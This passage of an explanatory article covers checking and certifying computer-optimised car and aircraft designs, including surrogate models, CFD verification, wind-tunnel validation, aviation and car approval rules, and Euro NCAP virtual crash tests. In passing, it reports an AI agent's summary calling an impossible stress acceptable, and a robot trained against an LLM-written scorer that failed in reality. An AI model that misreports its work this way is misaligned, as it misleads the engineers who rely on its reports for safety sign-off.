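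Adding training data near the designs the search finds addresses the cause of the error. For the SUV, Fan and colleagues simulated more shapes around the false winner, trained the surrogate further and searched again, which raised the simulated reduction from 16 to 29 counts. The extra simulations can take a long time: at four hours each, the 150 for the unfamiliar sedan would occupy one computer for 25 days. Before searching, Song and colleagues choose half their training examples to fill gaps in the range of performance, but finding suitable coils takes extra computing.

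Ren and colleagues, at Baidu and the company IAT, combine several of these ideas in a policy they call "screen-and-escalate". The surrogate ranks many cars, but when its uncertainty about a car exceeds a set threshold, it gives no prediction and the car goes to full simulation. Ren and colleagues would let engineers rely heavily on the surrogate for small changes, such as a few degrees of spoiler angle, but for a completely new underbody they would use it only for a first selection and simulate every promising candidate.

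The simulations take the most time in this policy, only partly because of the solver. The table gives Ren and colleagues' typical times for one car.

| Stage | Hours |
|---|---|
| Cleaning up the digital shape | 2–8 |
| Dividing the surrounding space into cells | 4–24 |
| Setting up the solver | 1–4 |
| Running it and checking convergence | 12–48 |
| Processing the results | 1–2 |

That comes to 20 to 86 hours, and the job may also wait 6 to 36 hours for a computer. If a team screened 1,500 cars in a day and the surrogate gave no prediction for 2% of them, those 30 cars would need at least 600 hours of work in total. A manager under pressure could clear the backlog by raising the threshold, but that would let through the doubtful predictions the policy was meant to catch.

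### The error that re-simulation leaves

Re-simulating a design corrects the surrogate's errors but not the simulator's. Fan and colleagues describe their drag reductions as "CFD-validated", but they checked the final cars with the same simulator that had produced the training data. If that simulator underestimates the drag of a certain kind of rear spoiler, the surrogate will learn the error and the check will not reveal it.

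Errors that all the cars share cancel out when engineers compare them, but errors that vary with the shape bring back the optimiser's curse on a smaller scale. If engineers simulate 20 equally good finalists and the simulator's errors have a standard deviation of 2 counts, the finalist with the best result will look almost 4 counts better than it is.

The gap between simulation and reality can be much larger than that. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes a four-legged robot that learned to move in a simulator, where a program written by a language model scored its attempts. The researchers hadn't varied the simulated physics during training or told the language model to consider safety. The real robot's forward speed was 0.0 metres per second.

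Engineers need to test the optimised design itself. A simulator that matches wind-tunnel measurements of the original car may be less accurate for the new one, because the simulator's errors may be part of the reason the search selected the new shape.

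## Verifying the calculation and validating it against tests

Suppose a search proposes a new sedan body, and the simulator gives it a drag coefficient of 0.286. Engineers check the calculation before testing the shape in a wind tunnel, because a wrong calculation can match a test by luck. If a coarse mesh adds 10 counts of drag and a poor turbulence model removes 10, the errors cancel for this car but may not for the next one.

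MARIN's *Verification and Validation*, a guide from a Dutch maritime research institute, divides the checking of a calculation into two parts. Code verification checks the program for mistakes, and solution verification estimates the numerical error in a particular result.

### Looking for mistakes in the program

A wrong coefficient in an airflow program may change the calculated drag too little for anyone to notice. Engineers look for such mistakes by giving the program a problem whose exact answer they know. One such problem is slow flow between two parallel plates, where the speed is zero at each plate and follows a parabola in between.

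Few flows have an exact answer, and none of them resembles the flow around a car. The *method of manufactured solutions* gets round this by choosing the answer first and then working out which problem it solves. Take a program that should solve

u″ = s(x)

where u″ is the second derivative of u and s is a source, such as heat. The engineer picks u = sin x, whose second derivative is −sin x. With s = −sin x as its input, the program should therefore return sin x, which is exactly 1 halfway between 0 and π. The table shows the error at that point for a correct program and for one that makes the source 1% too large.

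| Cells | Error of the correct program | Error of the faulty program |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0083 | 0.0183 |
| 20 | 0.0021 | 0.0121 |
| 40 | 0.0005 | 0.0105 |

Halving the cell size divides the correct program's error by four. In general, the error is roughly proportional to hᵖ, where h is the cell size and p is the *order* of the method, so this program has an order of 2. According to *Model Validation and Uncertainty Quantification, Volume 3*, a second-order flow program should reach an order of 2 if the flow is smooth, while some simple structural elements should reach only 1. The faulty program's error levels off near 0.01. With only ten cells, an engineer could have blamed the whole error on the coarse mesh.

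The test checks only the parts of the program that it runs. For a gradient search, engineers also have to check a few of the adjoint slopes against slopes calculated from repeated simulations.

Software companies do much of this work for their customers, and thousands of users find further mistakes. Willem Doeland, a structures specialist at the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), told Keith Button of the magazine Aerospace America that bugs are more likely in software that a company develops and uses only in-house. The same concern applies to a script that a language-model agent has just written.

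### Is the mesh fine enough?

Even a program without mistakes gives only an approximate answer. To estimate the error, the engineer simulates the sedan on three meshes, halving the length of the cell edges each time, and gets drag coefficients of 0.296, 0.288 and 0.286. Celik and Ghia's *Procedure for Estimation and Reporting of Uncertainty Due to Discretization* describes the usual next steps.

1. Calculate the observed order from the two changes, which are 8 counts and 2 counts: p = ln(8 ÷ 2) ÷ ln 2 = 2. This matches the order that a second-order program should have.
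2. Estimate the result on an infinitely fine mesh: 0.286 − 0.002 ÷ (2² − 1) = 0.2853.
3. Calculate the *grid convergence index*, an error band for the finest mesh: 1.25 × (0.002 ÷ 0.286) ÷ (2² − 1) = 0.0029, or about 0.3%.

The factor of 1.25 is a safety margin. The band extends 0.8 drag counts either side of 0.286, which is small enough for most decisions about a car.

If the three results had been 0.290, 0.288 and 0.286, the finest mesh would have given the same drag coefficient. But the coefficient would still be falling by 0.002 with each refinement, so the observed order would be zero and the third step would divide by zero. There would be no way to estimate from these results where the drag coefficient would settle.

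Mesh studies take a lot of computing time. Halving the length of the cell edges gives eight times as many cells, and a simulation that follows the eddies over time usually also needs time steps half as long, so the work grows about sixteenfold. Each *DrivAerML* simulation took around 40 hours on 1,536 processor cores. Halving the edges would have raised the cell count from 160 million to 1.3 billion and the run time to nearly four weeks on the same machine. The team skipped the mesh study and used a mesh typical of current industrial practice. Larsson, Grover and colleagues have since refined a simulation of the same reference car to 1 billion cells (*Extreme Scale Automotive Aerodynamic Simulations*, 2026).

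Simulated drag also fluctuates as eddies form and drift away, so the program has to average it over time. *DrivAerML* stopped each run once the 95% confidence interval for the average had narrowed to ±1.5 counts. The difference between two such runs is uncertain by about ±2.1 counts, which is as large as the change in drag between the sedan's two finest meshes, so the sedan's observed order of 2 could be chance. Halving the uncertainty takes about four times as much simulated time.

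### Comparing the simulation with a test

Once the numerical error is known, the engineer can ask whether the equations themselves describe the real airflow. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) sets out a method in its *Standard for Verification and Validation in Computational Fluid Dynamics and Heat Transfer* (2009), which engineers call V&V 20. The comparison error is

E = S − D

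where S is the simulated value and D is the measured one. Neither is exact, so the engineer combines three uncertainties, each expressed as a standard deviation:

u_val = √(u_input² + u_num² + u_D²)

The first term covers inputs the engineer knows only approximately, such as the car's ride height in the tunnel. The second covers numerical error, and the third covers measurement error. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is a 95% chance that the model's own error lies within E ± 2u_val.

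Suppose the inputs contribute 1.5 counts, the tunnel 2 counts, and the mesh 0.4 counts, which is half the grid convergence index. The root sum of squares is about 2.5 counts, so the range extends twice that, about 5 counts, either side of E. The table shows two invented wind-tunnel results for the sedan.

| Measured Cd | Comparison error, E | Range for the model's error | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
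| 0.283 | +3 counts | −2 to +8 counts | Pass |
| 0.274 | +12 counts | +7 to +17 counts | Fail |

In the first case, the range includes zero, so the test gives no clear evidence that the model is wrong. In the second, the simulator almost certainly overestimates the drag, and a finer mesh won't help.

A bad wind tunnel would make the test easier for the model to pass. If the measurement uncertainty were 10 counts, the second range would run from −8 to +32 counts and include zero. Engineers should therefore decide beforehand how large an error they can accept. With a limit of 10 counts, the first simulation is good enough and the second probably isn't. With the bad tunnel's measurements, engineers couldn't tell whether the second was good enough.

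A failed validation can also mean that the model leaves out some physics. In ASME's worked example, a finned tube for exchanging heat, the comparison is made first with a simple model and then with one that includes how well heat crosses the joint between fin and tube.

### How close car simulations come

The best public evidence comes from the Automotive CFD Prediction Workshops, where many teams simulate the same car and compare their results with wind-tunnel data. *Overview and Summary of the First Automotive CFD Prediction Workshop* covers 53 sets of results from nine groups. The results varied widely, and more for the estate version of the DrivAer reference car than for the fastback.

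Different meshes could have caused some of that variation, so the organisers of the second workshop supplied two meshes. *Towards a Standardized Assessment of Automotive Aerodynamic CFD Prediction Capability* (Hupertz, Lewington and colleagues, 2022) reports that the 65 results from 22 participants still varied considerably, even among teams with the same mesh and turbulence model. Some simulations matched the measured flow very well, while others that used almost the same approach gave very different predictions. These results support the view of NIST, the US standards institute, that the credibility of a wind simulation depends partly on how well the analysts understand their model.

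*GPU-accelerated Linear Algebra for Coupled Solvers in Industrial CFD Applications with OpenFOAM* (2024) compares several workshop results for this car and finds drag within 10% of the measurements but general disagreement on lift. For a car with a Cd of 0.286, 10% is 29 counts, about as much as a large improvement would reduce drag.

Datasets for training surrogates have the same problem. The next table compares simulation and measurement for the notchback DrivAer in *DrivAerStar* (2025), *DrivAerNet++* (2024) and *DrivAerML*.

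| Dataset | Measured Cd | Simulated Cd | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| *DrivAerStar* | 0.279 | 0.277 | −2 counts |
| *DrivAerNet++* | 0.246 | 0.234 | −12 counts |
| *DrivAerML* | 0.255 | 0.274 | +19 counts |

The measured values differ because the teams used different wind tunnels and versions of the car, so this isn't a fair ranking of the simulators. But it shows that the errors go in both directions. At the third workshop, every simulation that followed the larger eddies overestimated the DrivAer's drag. Page and Walle (2022) report that most simulations in the second workshop underestimated the drag of the Windsor body, a much simpler shape. Engineers therefore can't correct the errors by subtracting the same number of counts from every result.

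An optimiser relies on predictions of how much each change would help, and simulators can get these wrong too. In the wind tunnel, small air deflectors ahead of the DrivAer's front wheels cut its drag by 13 counts. The *DrivAerML* simulation predicted a cut of 7 counts, and averaging noise of about 2 counts can't explain the gap. A search using this simulator would underestimate the drag reduction by about half. The simulation also predicted that the deflectors would increase lift slightly, but in the tunnel they reduced it. The 6-count error is within the tolerance of the United Nations rules for official drag figures, but carmakers aim for 1 or 2 counts.

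*DrivAerML* attributes the remaining disagreements to differences between its simulated open road and the real wind tunnel, because other teams' simulations disagreed with the tunnel in the same way. That may be right, but simulations that use similar turbulence models can also share a modelling error. Simulating the tunnel itself would help separate the two causes. *Correlating CFD and experimental vehicle aerodynamics using multi-fidelity simulation approaches* (Landi, 2026) takes this approach, simulating each design both on an open road and in a digital copy of the tunnel. Real tunnels don't fully agree with each other either, and the front lift measured on the same reference car differed by up to 48 counts across three of them.

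A carmaker that has refined its method on its own cars can do better. In the comparison by Beves and colleagues, JLR's best method simulated the larger eddies and the physical turning of the wheels. With corrections, its predicted drag was between 2% too low and 4% too high in 80% of cases. An extra calibration step brought more than 95% of cases within 2%, or about 6 counts for the sedan. But a calibration based on existing JLR cars may not suit a shape unlike any of them.

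### The validated range

ASME's *Introduction to VVUQ* (2025), a set of teaching slides, shows a model's validated range as a region on a chart of its inputs. Predictions inside the region are interpolations, and those outside it are extrapolations. If a carmaker has tested cars with rear windows at 22°, 26° and 30°, a prediction for 28° falls between two tests, but one for 35° goes beyond them all. The airflow can also change abruptly between 30° and 35°. On the Ahmed body, a block with a sloping back that researchers use as a simplified car, the air separates completely from the slope once the angle exceeds about 30°, and the drag suddenly drops.

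With many variables, predicting how a design will perform usually means extrapolating beyond past tests. If those tests cover 90% of the allowed range of each of 20 variables, a design picked at random has a 12% chance (0.9²⁰) of being within the tested range for all of them. An optimiser's designs are even less likely to be within it, because the best value of a variable is often at its limit.

This is a problem for machine-generated designs because companies pay for a search to find shapes their engineers would not have thought of, and past tests give the least information about those shapes. The datasets extrapolate in a similar way. *DrivAerNet++* states the assumption that checking the reference car justifies using the same method for its thousands of variants. *DrivAerML* compared simulations of two versions of one car with wind-tunnel measurements and then simulated 500 others.

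Trusting a model on an unfamiliar shape is more reasonable for a simulator than for a surrogate, since air obeys the same equations around any shape. A draft European aerospace standard from 2025, which iTeh Standards lists as *Verification and validation of numerical models and simulations*, covers only models based on physical equations, so it excludes surrogates trained purely on data. Even so, a simulator's approximation of turbulence may stop working on a new shape. Juan Alonso, a professor at Stanford, told Button that two common kinds of simulation agree for an aircraft in level cruise, where the air follows the surface smoothly, but their predictions of maximum lift differ by 10–15% near a stall, where the air separates from the surface.

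It therefore makes sense to judge how familiar a design is by its airflow as well as its dimensions. A longer bonnet may have little effect on the airflow, but a search for low drag will favour shapes on which the simulated air stays attached a little further back than on existing cars. Simulators are bad at predicting where air separates.

Other industries extrapolate too. *Certification by Analysis* (Santandrea, Damiano and Anisimov, 2025) describes how RISE, a Swedish research institute, tests scaffolding. RISE loads a real section 8 metres high until it fails, and accepts its computer model if the predicted failure load and movements are within 10% of the measured ones. It then uses the model to calculate the strength of a scaffold 24 metres high. Safety factors cover the uncertainty, but Santandrea and colleagues point out that it is hard to tell how conservative the result is.

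That scaffold is at least a taller version of the one RISE tested. For an unfamiliar car body, engineers can build and test a shape halfway between the current car and the proposed one, and then the proposed shape itself. If the simulator's predictions match both tests, the next search has a wider validated range.

### From material samples to the whole car

Engineers use a *test pyramid* to check whether a body is strong enough and how long its parts will last, which wind-tunnel tests can't show. The bottom level consists of many cheap tests of small material samples, which show how much the strength varies. The next levels test structural details such as a welded joint, then complete components such as a door. The top level consists of a few expensive tests of large assemblies or the whole product. An aircraft maker, for example, uses cables to pull the wings of a complete aeroplane upwards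 past the required load until the wings snap.

Tests at the upper levels reveal problems that tests of samples can't, such as two kinds of buckling that combine. Tests at the middle levels save money because products share many details. A carmaker that has tested one type of spot weld can use the results for thousands of welds of that type. But a bracket from topology optimisation may branch like a tree root and have no joint that anyone has tested, so its engineers have to rely more on tests of the complete bracket.

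Physical tests also have errors, but they can be more consistent than calculations. Santandrea and colleagues describe a comparison where some laboratories tested steel beams under fire loads and others simulated the same test, all following the relevant standards. The simulated results varied more than the physical ones, and in about 13% of cases they were less conservative.

How many tests are enough depends on the question. Two cars off the same production line have nearly the same drag, so one good wind-tunnel test reveals a lot. A rare failure is much harder to rule out. If each part has a probability p of failing, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest failure rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

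p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |

A door latch that works 60 times out of 60 could therefore still fail about once in 20 crashes. The trials must also be independent and realistic. Engineers who test 60 latches made from one batch of steel learn little about latches made from the next, and opening one latch 60 times on a warm day doesn't test whether it will open in frost.

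Engineers can learn more from each part by loading it until it breaks. Take the steel tube from the earlier reliability example, with a calculated failure chance of 1 in 10,000. Confirming that by counting successes would take 30,000 tubes. Suppose engineers instead break ten tubes and find an average strength of 14.6 kN with a standard deviation of 0.73 kN, as the calculation assumed. With ten tubes, the true standard deviation could plausibly be from 0.50 to 1.33 kN, which puts the chance of failure between about 1 in 50,000 and 1 in 350. Breaking the ten tubes is far more informative than recording ten successes, but the estimate relies on the bell curve being right for tubes much weaker than any of the ten.

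Tests can also be dangerous, which is another reason to do the calculations first. In 2011 a Gulfstream G650 business jet crashed during a take-off test for its certification, killing all four people on board. US investigators concluded that simulating the planned take-off speeds beforehand could have shown that they were too low.

### Testing the printed part

Samples at the bottom of the pyramid are useful only if they are made of the same material as the product. With rolled steel, engineers can cut the sample and the product from the same sheet. A 3D printer makes the metal and the shape at the same time, so two parts printed from the same powder can differ in strength.

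In a common metal-printing process, a laser melts powder in layers a few hundredths of a millimetre thick. Where it fails to melt a spot completely, it leaves a flat gap between two layers. A pull along the layers hardly affects the gap, but a pull across them tends to open it, much as wood splits along the grain. A bracket printed standing up can therefore be weaker than the same bracket printed lying down.

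A part's shape affects how it cools. A thin strut loses heat differently from a thick flange, so its metal can have a different internal structure. An overhang rests on loose powder and often comes out rough underneath. Uneven cooling also leaves stresses that can bend the part when it is cut off the base plate.

Roughness is especially harmful to *fatigue* life, the number of times a part can bear a repeated load before it cracks. Fatigue cracks usually start at the surface, and a groove as deep as the radius of its tip roughly triples the stress there. Life can fall steeply as stress rises. If it falls with the fifth power of stress, a 50% increase cuts it to about an eighth. Machining or polishing helps, but the tools may not reach the inside of the branching shapes that topology optimisation often produces.

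Small errors in size matter too. If a round strut designed to be 1 mm thick is made 0.9 mm thick, its stress under the same load rises by 23%. By the same fifth-power rule, it will last about a third as long as intended. It will also buckle at about two thirds of the load that would buckle a 1 mm strut.

Most optimisers assume solid metal that is equally strong in every direction and has exactly the planned dimensions. Engineers can scan the finished bracket with X-rays to find its real shape and the larger gaps inside it, then rerun the simulation on the scanned shape. They can also print small test bars beside each bracket to catch a bad batch of powder, although a thick bar won't reproduce the metal in a thin strut. To find out how long the bracket lasts, they have to repeatedly load finished brackets, with the surface that customers will get, until they crack. If the supplier later turns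 the bracket on its side to fit more into the printer, the fatigue tests need repeating even though the drawing hasn't changed.

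## How machine-generated designs are certified

A printed bracket that has passed its fatigue tests still needs approval before an airline can fly with it. Aviation authorities judge the part by the evidence for it, whether a person or an optimiser chose its shape. Patrick Safarian, a fatigue specialist at the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told a conference in 2018, "The FAA approves the data, not the analytical technique." Digital Engineering's *Live from CAASE* reports that he also said the agency has no list of approved analysis tools and that the only software it approves is the software in the aeroplane. A company may use any analysis method if it can show that the results are accurate enough or err on the safe side.

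EASA, the European aviation agency, doesn't seem to have special rules for designs made by AI, so a European aircraft maker that designs with AI follows the ordinary rules. EASA's *Overview of planned, under development, and final Certification Memoranda*, dated 17 December 2025, lists guidance on subjects from hot-air balloons to 3D printing, but none on AI-made designs. *Aeroelastic certification with EASA* (Garcia, 2026), by one of the agency's structures experts, still lists AI surrogate models under future developments.

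### Proving that an aircraft structure is strong enough

EASA's *CS 25.301 Loads* and the rules that follow it set two levels of load for large aeroplanes. The *limit load* is the largest load engineers expect in service, and the *ultimate load* is normally 1.5 times as large. If a bracket has a limit load of 10 kN, it must carry 10 kN without harmful permanent bending and 15 kN for at least three seconds without failing.

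Rule CS 25.307 requires the company to show that the structure is strong enough in every critical loading condition. The company may rely on analysis alone only if experience has shown that the analysis is reliable for that kind of structure. For complex structures, EASA considers computer models reliable only after full-scale tests have validated them. The FAA's *Proof of Structure* (2014) gives nearly identical guidance, because Europe and the United States harmonised their rules.

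Both agencies sort structures into three classes:

| Class | How it compares with tested designs | Usual evidence |
|---|---|---|
| New | Significantly different layout, details, load paths or materials | Analysis, plus new tests to limit and ultimate load |
| Similar new | Comparable layout, load paths and materials | Analysis that earlier tests have validated, plus a few new tests |
| Derivative | Nearly identical, including the stress levels | Analysis, supported by earlier tests |

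A structure counts as new unless the company can justify another class. For example, the FAA says a heavier version of an aircraft might need no new tests if it has thicker parts and bigger fasteners but the same general layout. Even changing the spacing of the ribs might require some tests.

The airliner wing that Aage and colleagues optimised has curved and diagonal members, and would almost certainly count as a new design. An existing wing with only its skin thickness optimised might count as a derivative. The amount of testing depends on how much a design differs from ones already tested. This is sensible, but it makes the most original designs the most expensive to approve, so a company can save money by restricting the search to familiar layouts.

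A company can also prove strength by testing alone. If the structure has only one path for the load, the test load must be higher, because the tested part may be made of unusually strong metal. The FAA accepts a factor of 1.15 for metals, which would raise the bracket's ultimate test load from 15 to 17.25 kN. Structures that can pass the load to other members when one breaks don't need the factor. An optimiser that minimises weight tends to remove spare members, so its designs may need the higher test load more often.

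The loads are also predictions. EASA generally requires flight measurements to validate them on a new type of aeroplane, and lists winglets and significant changes in wing section among the features that need closer examination. These flights normally don't need to go beyond about 80% of the limit load, so engineers still have to extrapolate from there to the limit. If the calculations underestimate the measured loads, EASA expects the company to find out why before applying an overall correction factor.

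### What makes a simulation credible

EASA's *Modelling & Simulation* (2020), better known as CM-S-014, deals with this question in detail for aircraft structures. The agency published it as a proposal in July 2020. In December 2025, EASA still listed it as under review after public comments, and Garcia placed it among future developments in 2026. Even a final version would be non-binding. It is still the clearest public account of what an applicant should be ready to show:

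- The software works correctly, including any scripts that prepare the input or process the results.
- The company has a plan for comparing the model with tests, preferably one that EASA agreed to early in the project.
- The company knows the model's validated range and can justify any prediction outside it.
- The people who ran the simulations have the necessary training and experience.
- The company can reproduce the results for as long as the design remains in service.

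According to the memorandum, engineers commonly accept calculated deformations within 5% of the measured ones and strains within 10%, though EASA doesn't treat these as hard limits. The analysts should finish their predictions before they see the test results. Otherwise they could adjust the model until it fits one test, which may make it less accurate for every other condition.

Companies usually deal with uncertainty in their analysis by using safety factors and cautious assumptions, and EASA acknowledges that the resulting design may not be fully optimised. Applicants who want to remove some of that caution should study the uncertainties more closely. A company that uses an optimiser to save weight can easily remove some of it without meaning to.

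EASA also warns that minor changes can add up. A company might revise a bracket ten times, with each change too small to need a test, and end up with a shape that no test has covered.

CM-S-014 is about simulators, not neural surrogates, although EASA believes that much of it applies to other kinds of analysis. For now, a simpler way for a company to use a surrogate is to search with it, then support the application with simulations and tests of the winning design. The company must be able to reproduce the analysis that supported the approval, but it doesn't have to rerun the search years later, which could be impossible if a supplier has since replaced the AI model.

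AI used only to search for designs can still affect the evidence for certification. Suppose a surrogate picks ten of 5,000 load cases as the worst, and the company tests only those ten. The surrogate then affects which weaknesses the tests can find. EASA recommends that when a company uses simulations to decide what to test, it use the test results to check that choice.

### How much the authority sees

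According to EASA's *Additional information and links* (2026), the company proposes how it will show that it meets the rules, then submits test plans and reports for the agency to review and accept. For a large aeroplane this typically takes five years. Garcia puts the number of certification documents at about 1,500, of which EASA may review 40–70%. EASA looks more closely at novel or complex designs and at companies with a weaker record.

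Even a document that EASA reads may show little of the calculation behind it. Santandrea and colleagues explain that certifiers usually receive written reports without the computer models, and often have to treat a model as a black box. The level of detail varies between manufacturers. A certifier would probably notice an impossible stress but couldn't see a wrong boundary condition that produced a believable number, so the company's own engineers have to find that kind of mistake.

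The industry would like simulation to replace more of the testing. In 2021 NASA published a guide to certification by analysis that sets out a 20-year vision for doing this in flight and engine tests. Juan Alonso, who warned about the disagreement between simulations near a stall, co-wrote it. That disagreement matters for certification because the test flights have to explore near-stall conditions.

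Progress since then has been uneven. EUROCAE (2025), a European standards body for aviation, lists a new publication, ED-342, on using simulation to certify how an aircraft responds to its pilot. Urban Air Mobility News' *EUROCAE launches consultation on VTOL certification* describes it as guidance for aircraft that take off and land vertically. EASA's *Reliability of Composite Analysis* reports that certification of composite airframes still relies heavily on physical tests.

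### Approval of cars in Europe and the United States

In the European Union, a carmaker needs *type approval* before it can sell a new model. A national authority grants it after a testing organisation, known as a technical service, has checked representative vehicles. In the United States, the manufacturer itself certifies that its cars meet the federal safety standards, without advance approval from NHTSA, the road safety agency. NHTSA buys some cars already on sale, tests them, and can order a recall.

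A US manufacturer may therefore base its certificate on simulations if it has taken reasonable care, but the car has to pass if NHTSA crashes one. A European manufacturer has to convince someone beforehand, and the law specifies where simulation can count as evidence. *Regulation (EU) 2018/858 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2018) sets the conditions in its Annex VIII:

1. The manufacturer supplies a mathematical model detailed enough for the requirement in question.
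2. The manufacturer or technical service compares the model's results with those of a physical test and proves that they are comparable.
3. One of them sends the authority a validation report.
4. If a change to the model or software could invalidate the report, the authority must hear of it and may require a new validation.

In June 2024, the version of the annex in UK law listed 19 subjects. Many are about geometry, such as the driver's field of vision, the area that the wipers sweep and the size of the steps. Others involve strength, including door latches, towing devices and the rollover of a complete bus. The frontal and side crash tests for cars aren't on the list, so a carmaker can simulate thousands of these crashes during development but still has to crash a real car for approval.

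Annex VIII doesn't specify how closely the simulation must match the test. The authority can therefore set a standard that suits a wiper or a bus, but two authorities could set different standards for the same model.

### Euro NCAP's virtual crashes

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) does have numerical limits. It gives cars star ratings to help buyers compare their safety. This is a consumer rating and not an approval, so a carmaker may legally sell a car with a poor score. Euro NCAP's *Crash Protection Virtual Testing Protocol* (2025), in force since January 2026, makes simulations part of the rating in six steps:

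1. The carmaker chooses a digital crash-test dummy that meets Euro NCAP's requirements.
2. It simulates all the prescribed crashes and submits the results at least two weeks before the physical tests.
3. A laboratory carries out two of the crashes, using a car's body and interior on a sled that reproduces the deceleration.
4. Euro NCAP compares the laboratory's measurements with the predictions.
5. If they don't agree well enough, the carmaker may show that conditions in the laboratory differed from those in the simulation. It may then repeat the two simulations, correcting only the dummy's position, the initial shape of the seat, the belt's position and the deceleration.
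6. If the model passes, the simulated results for the other crashes count towards the rating.

The carmaker submits its predictions first, so it can't adjust them to fit the measurements. EASA recommends the same safeguard for aircraft. The carmaker must also use exactly the same model of the car for every crash.

The comparison has two parts. The first uses the *ISO score*, which measures how closely two curves agree, with 1 as a perfect match. For a frontal crash, the score must be above 0.5 for the sled, the shoulder belt, and the dummy's head, chest and pelvis. Where a sensor measures three directions, each direction's score is weighted in proportion to its peak reading. Suppose the head's peak acceleration is 40 g forwards, 5 g sideways and 5 g vertically, with scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0.3. The weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, so the head scores 0.53 and passes despite poor predictions in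 two directions.

The second part compares injury measures, such as chest compression. Each is expressed as a percentage of its limit, and the test and simulation must differ by less than 30 percentage points. This requirement applies only if the physical test reached at least half the limit. The results in this table are invented.

| Test result | Simulated result | Difference | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
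| 60% of the limit | 45% of the limit | 15 points | Pass |
| 60% | 31% | 29 points | Pass |
| 80% | 45% | 35 points | Fail |
| 45% | 90% | 45 points | Not compared |

In the second row, the simulation predicts only about half the measured injury and still passes. Klug, Ressi and colleagues explain in *Euro NCAP Virtual Testing in Frontal Impacts* that the thresholds have to be strict enough to create trust but achievable for carmakers, because the physical tests also vary and the digital dummies are imperfect. JLR and Nissan supported the two European pilot studies, and the associations of Europe's carmakers and parts suppliers shared the cost with Euro NCAP. This gave the project real cars and models, but also gave the industry a say in the limits it has to meet.

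The pilots used three sizes of dummy at 35, 50 and 56 km/h. The predictions for the head and chest were generally good enough, but those for the legs were poor in both pilots and in three more in China. In one European pilot, the simulation drastically underestimated the load on a passenger's lower leg. Klug and colleagues could not separate the effects of the dummy, the car model and variation between tests, so Euro NCAP left the legs out of the virtual assessment for now.

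Carmakers also currently know which two frontal crashes the laboratory will carry out, so they could tune their simulation models to those two at the expense of the rest. In 2026, Euro NCAP began choosing the physical tests at random for impacts on the far side of the car from the occupant, and it expects to do the same for frontal crashes by 2029. It can also order a physical test of any simulated crash that looks doubtful. This won't be possible for simulations of human bodies, which Euro NCAP plans to include in its ratings by 2029, because no laboratory can repeat them with a real person.

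### Two parts that reached testing

At NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center, the engineer Ryan McClelland uses commercial generative design software to make what he calls *evolved structures*. He specifies the loads, the surfaces where the part must meet other parts and any space that must stay clear, such as the path of a light beam. The software produces a shape within an hour or two. Some parts weigh up to two thirds less than conventional ones. McClelland warns that the software sometimes makes a structure too thin, so people have to inspect the result. NASA also analyses the stresses with its standard methods.

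One of these parts is a titanium support for EXCITE, a balloon-borne telescope for studying planets around other stars. The support joins aluminium to carbon fibre, two materials that expand by different amounts as the temperature changes. EXCITE made a test flight in 2024, which is further than most such parts get. But NASA needed only one support and could accept it for its own mission, whereas an aircraft maker needs an outside authority's approval and then has to make the same part many times.

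Airbus tried this with a cabin partition for its A320 airliner, which it presented with Autodesk in 2015. The partition separates the passengers from the galley and holds a folding seat for the cabin crew. Its printed aluminium-alloy frame made it 30 kg (45%) lighter than the existing version. In an emergency landing, the partition has to hold the seat and its occupant at a deceleration of 16 g. For the 77 kg dummy in the standard test, that is a force of about 12 kN, more than the weight of a small car.

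Airbus crash-tested the partition as a step towards certification and hoped to fly it in 2016. No airline is publicly known to use it. An airline would also care about the price, and the frame had to be assembled from more than 100 printed pieces.

### AI in the aircraft and AI in the design office

EASA has published guidance on machine learning in aviation and has begun to turn it into rules. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been drafting ARP6983, a standard for aviation products that contain machine learning. These efforts mainly address AI that works while the aircraft is in service. For example, a neural network that finds the runway in a camera image has to work in fog and snow, and at airports that were not in its training data. Its developers have to show that it performs safely in all the conditions for which they want approval.

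A network that proposes a bracket is used only during design, before the aircraft flies. Rules for how a network behaves in flight therefore don't specify how many tests an AI-designed bracket needs.

Some design tools do need approval of their own, which engineers call *qualification*. Aircraft software standards call for it when a tool replaces or automates a required step and nobody checks the tool's output. Suppose a language model writes the code that controls an aircraft's cargo door. The model doesn't need qualification if engineers review and test the code as thoroughly as they would a colleague's. But if another program does one of the required checks and nobody verifies its results, that program needs qualification, because an error in it could let a fault reach the aircraft.

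The standard for car electronics, ISO 26262, takes a similar approach. Engineers consider whether a tool could introduce a fault or fail to detect one, and how likely somebody is to notice if it does. In both cases, checking a language model's output takes less work than qualifying the model. Qualification requires evidence that a tool meets its specification, and it is hard to write a complete specification for a program that can answer almost any request.

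### Who answers for a failure

If an AI-designed bracket breaks, the company that holds the approval can't pass its duties on to the software. In European aviation, most companies that design aircraft must hold a *design organisation approval*. To get one, they must show that they have enough experienced staff and a system for checking their work. EASA expects applicants to document their partners' and subcontractors' simulations as well as their own, and a company that rents a design agent from a software supplier should expect the same requirement. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, so they are directly responsible to NHTSA.

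Inside an aircraft company, a *compliance verification engineer* checks the evidence and signs for it. The signature provides little assurance if the engineer reads only an AI agent's summary, which may describe an impossible stress as acceptable, as the compressor agent's summary did. Engineers may also be personally liable, depending on the country and how careless they were.

Under Annex VIII, the technical service that checks a car may accept software and help with the simulations from the manufacturer, but it remains responsible for having competent staff.

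Software suppliers are harder to hold responsible. Their contracts often limit what they owe a customer whose design fails, and an injured passenger has no contract with them. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product, along with digital manufacturing files such as the instructions for a 3D printer. A firm that sold a defective file for a bracket might therefore have to compensate someone the bracket injured. Courts will have to decide how far this liability extends, but the case against the supplier of a general design program looks weaker, because the program isn't part of the car and the carmaker had the chance to check its output.

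### Rules written after accidents

Many safety rules were written after something went wrong, so they may not cover a failure that only a new kind of design can have. The rules for car doors, for example, did not cover a failure specific to flush handles.

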